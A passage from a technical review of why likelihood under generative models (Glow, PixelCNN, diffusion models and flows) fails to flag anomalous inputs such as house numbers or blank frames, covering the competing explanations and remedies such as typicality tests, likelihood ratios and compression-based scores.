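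Glow and PixelCNN compute likelihood quite differently, yet the gap between photographs and house numbers is about one bit per dimension for both. Faces are the exception in the table, because PixelCNN correctly assigned them a lower likelihood than photographs.

The effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on photographs, the photographs correctly scored lower. Images of clothing also scored lower under a model trained on digits. Someone who tested a detector only in these cases would conclude that it was reliable.

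Stopping the training early would not have helped. House numbers had the better score throughout the training run, and the two curves never crossed.

The next possible cause of the high scores was the determinant in the flow's change-of-variables formula. Images of house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the formula's other term, the density of the noise, but their log-determinant was so much higher that their total was higher too. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow in which the determinant is the same for every input. House numbers still scored higher than the training photographs.

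They also trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods, to check whether the reversal was specific to one training run. The result was nearly identical.

The most extreme scores came from artificial images. Under the Glow model trained on photographs, a uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, the best of any input tested. That is about 1,800 bits for the whole image, compared with 10,600 for an average new photograph. Under the model trained on clothing, an entirely black image scored 0.339. Random pixels scored 15.773 under the photograph model and 8.686 under the clothing model, both worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform guess.

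A likelihood check would therefore catch a camera that produced static, but a camera that failed and sent plain grey frames could get the highest likelihood of any input the model had received.

### The densest images and the most probable text

These experiments scored existing images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) instead searched for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density.

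Karczewski and colleagues stopped the model's usual random denoising partway and followed a deterministic path towards the clean image with the highest probability density, given the noisy one. The path reaches that image exactly only if the data are Gaussian, but the method worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, they compared the path's endpoint with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image, and the endpoint had a higher density than all of them at every noise level.

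The results did not look like ordinary samples. The search produced blank images when it started from a high noise level and blurry pictures when it started from a low one. From a moderate level, it produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons.

In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always increased the likelihood, and stronger blurring increased it more. They also compared each image's likelihood with its size as a compressed PNG file, a rough measure of how much information it contains. Smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. The comparison used 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, including zero, so six in seven of the 1,344 images were artificially blurred. The correlation may well be weaker among ordinary sharp photographs, which vary much less in information.

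Karczewski and colleagues conclude that image generators should avoid both the densest and the sparsest regions. A planner that uses likelihood to choose among futures should do the same. Hassan and colleagues picked the best-scoring of 16 generated videos, so the result was still something the model would ordinarily produce. But an optimizer that searched for the single most likely future could end up with a blank or blurred one.

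Text models have had the same problem. In the late 2010s, the most probable output of a translation model was often an empty sentence, and language models that always chose highly probable continuations tended to repeat themselves. Suppose a translation model assigns a 1% probability to stopping before the first word, and 75% to each of the 20 words in the best translation. The translation's probability is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so the empty output is about three times as probable. Yet sampling from the model would return the empty output only about once in a hundred attempts. Repetitive text scores high for a similar reason, because each repeat of a phrase makes the next one easier to predict.

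### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm the effect but also show that it is less uniform than the first results suggested. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained a ResFlow, a flow design from 2019, on six image sets and tested ten pairings. With likelihood alone as the score, they obtained these results:

| Trained on | Anomalous images | AUROC |
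|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |

In all three total failures, the anomalies were house numbers. The models were only a little better than guessing at telling faces from photographs, whichever of the two they were trained on. Surprisingly, the model trained on clothing mostly identified handwritten digits as anomalous, whereas the Glow and PixelCNN models had scored them higher than clothing. Kim and Yoon enlarged these greyscale images and copied them into three colour channels, which may account for some of the difference. A failure with one model and one way of preparing the data therefore doesn't guarantee a failure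 with another.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem does not consistently fade as models fit their data better. They trained flows of several sizes on celebrity faces, and the ones with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalous. They also fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features that an image classifier extracts from ImageNet. Detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the estimated covariances with increasingly crude ones.

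A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Familiar data follow a Gaussian centred at 0, anomalies follow one centred at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model is a Gaussian of the same width with an adjustable centre. Placing the centre at 0 matches the distribution of the familiar data exactly and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving it far to the left, which training for likelihood would never do, makes the fit terrible but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the likelihood then falls from left to right across the data.

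Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a newer type of image generator. They found that its diffusion loss, a rough substitute for likelihood, could fail badly at detecting anomalous images.

A continuous normalizing flow moves data to noise gradually, along a path set by a learned velocity, instead of in a fixed number of layers. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a speech generator of this type, trained on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings, to find mispronounced sounds in the speech of 78 children. They scored each sound by its likelihood given the rest of the recording.

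Likelihood under the continuous flow had an AUROC of 0.641, so correct sounds tended to score higher than wrong ones, but not by much. The best detector in Cao and colleagues' comparison, which is based on speech recognition, reached 0.915. They also show one example of a reversal, in which a wrong vowel in "cat" scored higher than the correct one. The model did flag pure noise as anomalous.

Researchers still treat the reversal as an open limitation. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, cites it as a reason not to rely on a single likelihood score. But Kim and Yoon tested a flow much older than TarFlow and its successors, so we can't tell from their figures how badly the reversal affects the strongest current flows.

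### Where a low likelihood does identify anomalies

Likelihood works well when the familiar data are simple and the anomalies are more complicated, as with the models trained on house numbers. Choi and colleagues also found this with a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. Its approximate likelihood separated digits perfectly from clothing, random noise and letters in varied typefaces (notMNIST). It separated them less well from digits flipped left to right or upside down, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. For adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the model, the AUROC was 0, meaning that every one scored higher than the real digits.

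Likelihood also works well for detecting anomalies in tables of measurements. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features. They trained the flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half mixed with the anomalies. Likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and the runner-up had 0.836.

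Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal is rare in tabular data, but they count a case as a reversal only if most other detectors do better than likelihood by a clear margin. They attribute likelihood's failure on the yeast dataset to the difficulty of the data, because most of the other detectors also had an AUROC below 0.5 there. An engineer who needs a working detector would still have to reject likelihood for that dataset.

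Likelihood also did well on compact codes that neural networks had computed from images. It had the highest AUROC of seven deep-learning methods on codes for both CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, though its score was 0.953 on the first and only 0.584 on the second.

An agent that observes a handful of joint angles is closer to the tabular case, and one with a camera is closer to the image case. This is only an analogy because all of these experiments scored separate images, table rows or speech recordings, not the connected observations of an agent. Choi and colleagues discuss agents that explore by seeking out states unlike their past experience. They warn that, with high-dimensional observations, the state with the highest density may be one that the agent almost never encounters. An agent that measured novelty by low likelihood would then treat this rare state as the least novel.

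## Why a high density does not mean a familiar input

A flow trained on photographs gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, yet it never generates a house number. Researchers have proposed several explanations and disagree about whether a perfect model would also give house numbers the higher likelihood. If it would, the fault lies in using density to judge familiarity, and better training will not help. Otherwise, better training may solve the problem.

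### Predictable data score higher

The average log-likelihood of a dataset is minus its entropy, minus its KL divergence from the model. Engineers usually apply this identity to the kind of data a model was trained on. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, applied it to anomalous data as well. Write $p$ for the distribution of the familiar data, $r$ for that of the anomalous data and $q$ for the model. Subtracting one average from the other gives

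$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)] = H(p) - H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q).$$

The anomalous data score higher on average whenever the right-hand side is positive. The last term lowers their score for differing from the model's predictions, which is what a detector needs. But if the anomalous data are much simpler than the familiar data, the entropy difference can outweigh the last term.

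Anomalous data can receive a higher average log density than familiar data even when the model is perfect. Suppose the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the model matches it exactly, and the anomalous data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The anomalous data have 0.693 nats less entropy, and their KL divergence from the model is 0.318 nats, so their average log density is 0.375 nats higher. If we swap the two distributions, the anomalous data's average log density is 1.5 nats lower than the familiar data's, because their higher entropy and their KL divergence from the model both reduce it. The reversal between photographs and house numbers also occurs in only one direction.

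A higher average does not guarantee that most anomalies score higher. With a single value, the sample from the narrow Gaussian scores higher in 70% of pairs. With 3,072 independent values, the gap averages 1,152 nats with a standard deviation of only about 40, so the anomaly almost always scores higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a general bound. If the gap has a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the anomaly scores higher with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$.

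The figures for Glow, the flow in the original experiments, show how large these terms are for real images. Encoding house numbers takes 0.332 more bits per dimension with the model trained on photographs than with one trained on house numbers, so their KL divergence from the photograph model is at least 1,020 bits per image. The photograph model still gives house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than it gives photographs, so the entropy difference and the model's misfit to photographs must add up to at least 4,320 bits. Nobody knows how much of this comes from the entropy difference. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wanted to measure the two parts separately, but entropy is very hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions.

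### The same mean and a smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already derived a related explanation from the shape of the model's density. They approximated $\log q(x)$ near a point $x_0$ by a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term. If both datasets have their mean at $x_0$, the constant and linear terms cancel in the difference between their averages, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log q(x)] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[A\,(\Sigma_r - \Sigma_p)\right],$$

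where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log q$ at $x_0$, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, data that vary less around the mean score higher. In the Gaussian example, $A$ is −1 and the variances differ by −0.75, which again gives 0.375. The match is exact because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic.

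For the version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every input, the formula predicts that house numbers outscore photographs by

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the variance of the photographs minus that of the house-number images in red, green and blue, summed over all pixels, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's noise. The $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights, but they appear only as squares, so the prediction is positive whatever the network has learned. This fits the finding that neither stopping training early nor averaging five models removed the effect.

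Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that house numbers "sit inside" the distribution of photographs. To test this, they shrank the variance by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers rose. The formula also explains how a Glow model trained on ImageNet ranks the datasets, because ImageNet pictures vary the most, CIFAR photographs less and house numbers the least.

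They call the approximation crude, and variance alone cannot be the full explanation. Kim and Yoon trained an ordinary Glow on photographs and added Gaussian noise to the house numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels, brought the AUROC close to 1. This noise raises the variance of the house numbers by only about 0.2%, so their variance is still well below that of the photographs.

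This is probably because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If two neighbours each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to each raises their total variance by only 1% but doubles the variance of the difference between them. Under a perfect Gaussian model, this lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.5 nats per pair, or about 770 nats for an image with 1,536 such pairs. The general formula can account for this through the off-diagonal entries of $A$, but the simplified version for Glow uses only the variance of each pixel.

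### Density and probability mass

A model may never generate the inputs to which it gives the highest density, because density is probability per unit of volume. A region's total probability, or mass, depends on both its density and its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour image, is densest at its centre, because its log-density at $x$ is a constant minus $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each with mean 1, so a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre. Its log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre. More than 99% of samples lie between 53.4 and 57.4 from the centre.

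Almost no samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions fall near the centre, because there is so little space there. A ball around the centre that reaches half the typical distance of a sample has $2^{-3072}$ times the volume of one that reaches the full distance. The density inside the smaller ball is at most $e^{1536}$, or about $2^{2216}$, times the density at the typical distance, so the probability that a sample lands in the smaller ball is at most about $2^{-856}$.

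The region that contains nearly all the samples is the typical set. For this Gaussian, it consists of the points whose negative log-density per dimension is close to the entropy per dimension,

$$\left| -\frac{1}{D}\log p(x) - \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e) \right| \le \delta,$$

for some small $\delta$. According to the typical-set account, house numbers resemble the centre of the Gaussian: they lie in a region that is dense under the distribution of photographs but too small for photographs to fall into. *SCOPED* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies with diffusion models, still explains the failure of likelihood in this way.

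A point can have a typical density and still look nothing like a sample. For example, a vector with the value 1 in all 3,072 places has exactly the typical density but doesn't look like random noise. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video world models, therefore describes a noise vector as typical only if several statistics, including likelihood, are all close to their expected values.

A simple model can reproduce the reversal on images. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to photographs. With house numbers as the anomalies, its AUROC was 0.02, even worse than the 0.16 of a deep autoregressive model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from the geometry of high dimensions rather than a defect of deep networks. But a Gaussian is also a very poor model of photographs,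 so a bad fit could explain the result equally well. Wang and colleagues also caution that the concentration of probability this explanation requires has been proved only for certain families of distributions, which do not cover natural images in general.

### Inputs with fewer ways to vary

The volume around an input depends on its local intrinsic dimension, the number of ways the input can change slightly and still be an image of the same kind. A plain digit on a black background can change in fewer ways than a textured shirt. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* to explain how a model can give an input a high density without ever generating it.

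They illustrate the idea with a model in three dimensions. Most of its probability lies on a thin sheet, and a tiny share $\delta$ lies on a thin thread far away. The sheet extends a distance $\sigma$ in two directions and the thread in only one, while both have thickness $\varepsilon$ in the remaining directions. The ratio of the density at the centre of the thread to that at the centre of the sheet is

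$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the density is 1,000 times as high on the thread as on the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

The same reasoning explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If the anomalies had more ways to vary than the familiar data, a high density on them would add up to a large probability, and the model would often generate them. Maximum likelihood training strongly penalizes this because it would leave less probability for the training data.

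Kamkari and colleagues assume that photographs and images of house numbers do not overlap, so the model's high density on house numbers is an error. The error covers so little volume that the model can still be very accurate everywhere else.

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) provides more direct evidence that images differ in this way. It describes a model for estimating the density of natural images, and reports that both probability and local dimension vary considerably with an image's content. The estimated probabilities did not depend on which images were used for training, so chance features of the training set cannot explain these differences, although a bias shared by all models of the same design could.

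### Changing the encoding changes the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection: the ranking of inputs by density depends on how we write the inputs down. Suppose an invertible function $f$ converts the data to another encoding. No information is lost, so an anomaly should remain an anomaly. But the density changes, as it does in a normalizing flow:

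$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = p(x) \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}.$$

Suppose a camera stores each brightness $v$, between 0 and 1, as the square root of the light intensity, and the true density of stored values is $0.5 + v$. A dark pixel with $v = 0.1$ then has a density of 0.6, and a bright one with $v = 0.9$ has a density of 1.4. If we record the light intensity $v^2$ instead, we divide each density by $2v$. The dark pixel then has the higher density, 3.0 against 0.78, although both encodings describe the same light.

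Summed over an image's 3,072 values, the changes from the new encoding raise the log-density of a uniformly dark image by about 9,700 bits relative to a uniformly bright one. This is almost three times the gap between house numbers and photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an encoding can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. In one dimension, let $s(x)$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number, and let the encoding $f$ have slope $p(x)/s(x)$. Dividing the old density $p(x)$ by this slope gives the new density, $s(x)$. If $s(x) = 1$, every input has the same density, so likelihood can no longer distinguish between them.

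Requiring the encoded data to follow a standard distribution does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of any two points by rotating a small neighbourhood that contains both, without changing the overall distribution. So even a learned encoder that turns images into perfect Gaussian noise may not give anomalies a low density. The typical-set condition has the same weakness because it also depends only on the density.

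The argument applies to densities, so it cannot explain every reversal. The autoregressive model PixelCNN also scored house numbers above photographs, but it assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and renaming those values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh reply that discrete data involve a similar choice, because someone has to decide which inputs count as the same. Suppose a text world model can describe a closed door in only one way but an open door in 100 equally likely ways. If the door is open 90% of the time, each description of an open door has a probability of 0.9%, while the single description of a closed door has a probability of 10%, even though the door is closed less often.

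### Why model comparison is unaffected

The choice of encoding does not affect the comparison of two models on the same data. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the densities of two models, both change by the same factor at each input, so

$$\log q_A^{\text{new}}(f(x)) - \log q_B^{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \log q_A(x) - \log q_B(x).$$

Another model might give every stored value a density of 1. At the dark pixel, the true model and this one have densities of 0.6 and 1 in the original encoding, and 3 and 5 in terms of light intensity. The ratio is the same in both cases. For any record, the change of encoding also leaves the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods unchanged.

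KL divergence is also unaffected, because it is an average of such log-ratios, but the entropy of continuous data does change. If we re-encode the earlier Gaussian example so that the familiar data become uniform, the KL divergence of the anomalous data stays at 0.318 nats, while the entropy difference drops from 0.693 to 0.318. The two terms now cancel, so the anomalies no longer score higher. The entropy explanation therefore holds for a particular encoding and does not show that house numbers are inherently more probable than photographs.

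So engineers can still use likelihood to train world models and choose between them, subject to the problems with samples described earlier. But the encoding matters when they compare different inputs under one model, either to judge whether an observation is familiar or to pick the most likely of several futures.

Two models compared by likelihood must be scored in the same encoding, so world models with different encoders should be compared by the likelihood of the original observations, not by densities in their own latent codes. The score must also be a true likelihood, which includes the determinant when the encoding changes. Squared error recalculated in a new encoding does not include it, so the ranking of the models can change. Suppose model A predicts 0.2 for a pixel whose stored brightness is 0.1, model B predicts 0.95 for a pixel whose stored brightness is 0.9, and neither makes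 any other errors. B has the smaller squared error in stored brightness (0.0025 against 0.01), but if light intensity is the square of stored brightness, A has the smaller squared error in intensity (0.0009 against 0.0086).

### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that real models give house numbers high density because of errors in the models. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, even after infinitely many attempts. If house numbers have zero probability under that distribution, a perfect model gives them zero density, and likelihood always detects them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this argument. If the two distributions do not overlap, the KL divergence of house numbers from a perfect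 model is infinite, and no entropy difference can outweigh it.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary definition of familiar inputs. Suppose each input is a list of 100 bits, and each bit has a 75% chance of being 1. The typical set consists of lists with about 75 ones. It excludes the list of all ones, although that list is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular list with 75 ones. Replacing one of the lists with 75 ones with the list of all ones would raise the set's total probability without changing its size. High probability and small size are therefore not reasons to prefer the typical set.

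The estimation view is compatible with the fact that these models fit their data well and never seem to generate house numbers, because a tiny error can be enough to rank anomalous images above familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 100 anomalous images that never occur. A model spreads 99.99% of its probability evenly over the familiar images and 0.01% evenly over the anomalous ones. Each anomalous image then has a slightly higher probability than each familiar one. But the model generates an anomaly only once in 10,000 samples, and its average negative log-likelihood on familiar images is 13.8156 nats, compared with 13.8155 for a perfect model.

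The effect can be far more extreme for real images. Suppose a model generates a house number once in a million samples, and gives house numbers a density about 3,300 bits higher than photographs. House numbers must then occupy about $2^{-3320}$ of the volume that photographs do. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about half as much room for variation per value. Generating the occasional house number would raise the model's loss by only about a millionth of a nat per photograph, far too little to detect in any fit score.

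The weak point is the assumption that the distributions do not overlap, which Zhang and colleagues admit nobody can test. Le Lan and Dinh point out that any Gaussian noise in either set of images makes that set's density positive everywhere. That removes the infinite KL divergence, but it does not make house numbers probable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 brightness levels, and the nearest possible photograph differs from a house number by 20 levels at every value, the house number's log density is about 32 nats per value lower than the photograph's. The entropy explanation can therefore apply to a perfect model of photographs only if the distributions overlap substantially.

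### What flows learn from neighbouring pixels

If estimation error is the cause, something must bias it towards simple images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the source of that bias inside the flows. A typical layer predicts half of the pixels from the other half, often split in a checkerboard pattern, then subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. A larger scale factor raises the likelihood by increasing the Jacobian determinant, but it also enlarges any prediction error, which lowers the density of the output under the flow's noise distribution. A large factor therefore raises the likelihood overall only where the prediction is accurate.

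In most images, a pixel is similar to its neighbours. A flow trained only on images of clothing can therefore predict the missing pixels of a handwritten digit. Large areas of a single colour are the easiest to predict, so simple images receive the highest likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious mechanism, in which one layer encodes information that the next layer can use. They made each layer predict one half of an image from the other, so that it could no longer rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, as expected, but later layers were almost perfectly accurate. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer had used it.

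Several experiments confirmed that the network's design affects the ranking. When information had to pass through three layers before the flow could use it to predict the same part of the image, clothing scored higher than digits on average. Narrowing the networks inside the layers had the same effect, and the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. Two models that fit clothing about equally well can therefore rank clothing and digits in opposite orders, and at most one can be right about the true distribution. For faces and house numbers, the changes reduced the problem but did not solve it.

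Flows can also learn to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but ordinary likelihood training does almost nothing to reward a model for learning the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows learned to do so. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with an autoregressive model and found no loss of fit to the familiar images.

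A flow trained on features from an image classifier also did much better than one trained on pixels. The AUROC was close to 1 when faces or house numbers were the familiar data, and 0.73 when photographs were familiar and house numbers were not. Each image still had 1,792 features, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so the improvement cannot be due to low dimension alone. Le Lan and Dinh's argument still applies, because another encoding of the same features could produce a different ranking.

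### Testing the explanations, and an experiment with pure noise

A decisive test of whether estimation error makes anomalies score higher than familiar images would need images from a known distribution, which a simulator could provide, and anomalies that the simulator could never produce. If estimation error is the cause, the anomalies' scores should fall below those of the familiar images as the model approaches the true distribution. If the anomalies still score higher under the true density, estimation error cannot explain it. Held-out likelihood alone cannot settle the question, because the harmful errors may hardly affect it.

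A trained flow can serve as a known distribution, because it is by definition a perfect model of its own samples. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing assigned clearly lower likelihoods to its own samples than to handwritten digits. So a perfect model of an image-like distribution can rank anomalies above its own data. A perfect model of real clothing might not, since the flow's distribution may contain the kind of error that Zhang and colleagues describe.

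Kim and Yoon gave the flow Gaussian noise instead of images. They first used a pretrained image classifier to measure how similar each test image was to its closest training image, then made the noise stronger for less similar images. The table shows the AUROC for the original images, the noise, and the similarity score alone.

| Trained on | Anomalous images | Likelihood of the image | Likelihood of the noise | Similarity alone |
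|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

The classifier, not the flow, separated the anomalies here, and the strength of the noise carried that information to the flow. The flow only had to give stronger noise a lower likelihood, which it did so reliably that almost no information was lost. Kim and Yoon conclude that flows rank inputs mainly by entropy, not by image content.

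The result supports the entropy account as a description of how trained flows behave, but it does not settle the dispute over estimation error. A flow that had learned only the correlations between neighbouring pixels would also give stronger noise a lower likelihood, because noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours.

Another experiment by Kim and Yoon suggests that entropy is not the only influence on detection. They trained Glow on several image sets and tested each model on pure noise of increasing strength. The model trained on house numbers detected weaker noise than the models trained on CIFAR photographs, as its simpler training data would suggest. The model trained on faces behaved much like the house-number model, even though Kim and Yoon consider the faces comparable to CIFAR-10 in entropy. They attribute the difference between the face and CIFAR-10 models to the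 KL divergence between the anomalous data and the model, which an engineer cannot calculate without knowing in advance what the anomalies will be.

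## Testing whether a situation is unfamiliar to the model

Because plain images can get very high likelihoods, a simple likelihood threshold would probably miss a broken camera that sends blank frames. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to score still images of a single random colour. The AUROC was 0.024 for Glow and 0.006 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, so a blank image had a higher likelihood than a photograph in at least 97% of pairs.

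We can only infer that the same would happen with an agent's camera, because a world model scores each frame given the earlier ones. The first blank frame after a busy scene may well get a low likelihood, but a model that has learned that consecutive frames look alike may easily predict the second. A frozen screen is harder to catch because it shows a real picture of familiar surroundings. It is wrong only given what the agent did, for instance if the agent turned left and the view stayed the same. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) points out that most detectors judge static inputs and ignore how observations depend on context and actions.

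### Typicality tests

One fix is to flag an input as unfamiliar when its likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Serrà and colleagues scored each image by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. With the Glow model, this raised the AUROC from 0.024 to 0.963 for blank images and from 0.083 to 0.845 for images of house numbers. But it lowered the AUROC for faces from 0.621 to 0.458, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

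Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply the same idea to a batch of $M$ inputs. Their test raises an alarm if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log q(x_m) - \hat{H} \right| > \epsilon,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set $\epsilon$, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and choose a value that only 1% of them exceed. The test needs no second model and no examples of anomalies.

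The test does need batches of images. With Glow trained on photographs, it caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Averaging over $M$ independent images shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, so a small shift becomes visible. Ten consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so an agent would gain much less from them. It would have to space the frames out and so wait longer for a result.

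Larger batches do not help when familiar and anomalous inputs have the same average likelihood. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave images of letters in varied typefaces almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test caught only 1% of batches of 25 letter images.

### Likelihood ratios and compressed size

Another approach compares the world model $q$ with a background model $b$, which should capture what all images have in common. The score is $\log q(x) - \log b(x)$, and a low value suggests an anomaly. Averaged over anomalous data with distribution $r$, it is

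$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[\log q(x) - \log b(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, b) - \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy of the anomalous data, which can give simple images a high likelihood, cancels out of the score. The score also stays the same if we change the encoding, but it now depends on the choice of background model.

Serrà and colleagues describe a version of the likelihood ratio by Ren and colleagues, who train the background model on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. This requires a second round of training and two settings to tune. The reported AUROC was 0.912 for photographs against house numbers. In a later comparison by Kamkari and colleagues using a flow, likelihood ratios reached only 0.299 on that pair. They also did much worse than plain likelihood when house numbers were the familiar data and faces were the anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.099 compared with 0.996.

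Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary lossless image compressor as the background model instead. If it stores an image in $L(x)$ bits per dimension, it implicitly gives the image a probability of $2^{-D\,L(x)}$. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 q(x) - L(x),$$

and a higher value means a more anomalous input. It is positive when the general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does.

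Suppose a model trained on cluttered photographs receives three images. The compressed sizes below are illustrative, but the model's scores are close to the averages that Serrà and colleagues measured for PixelCNN++.

| Image | Model, bits per dimension | Compressed size, bits per dimension | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey frame | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Familiar cluttered photograph | 2.20 | 4.00 | −1.80 |
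| Random static | 8.20 | 8.00 | 0.20 |

The grey frame looks far more familiar than the photograph by likelihood alone, but the correction reverses the ranking. The compressor can store the grey frame in almost no space, so the model's low score on it is unremarkable, whereas the model predicts the photograph much better than the compressor does. Random static also stands out, because neither the model nor the compressor can predict it.

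The method needs no extra training. With Glow and the FLIF compressor, it raised the AUROC from 0.024 to 1.000 for blank images, from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces. However, its performance depends on the compressor. When the familiar data were clothing and the anomalies were digits, Glow's AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Subtraction is also a crude correction. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports that images with identical compressed sizes could have widely different likelihoods under PixelCNN++. The correction, like likelihood ratios, can also worsen detection in cases that were easy without it. Kamkari and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 when house numbers were the familiar data and photographs were the anomalies.

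### Ensembles of generative models

Choi and colleagues train several generative models from different random starting points and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC),

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log q_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log q_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the models. Averaging alone did not fix the reversal, as the earlier experiment with five Glow models showed. WAIC also subtracts the variance, which penalizes inputs on which the models disagree. Choi and colleagues used five models, so training and scoring cost five times as much.

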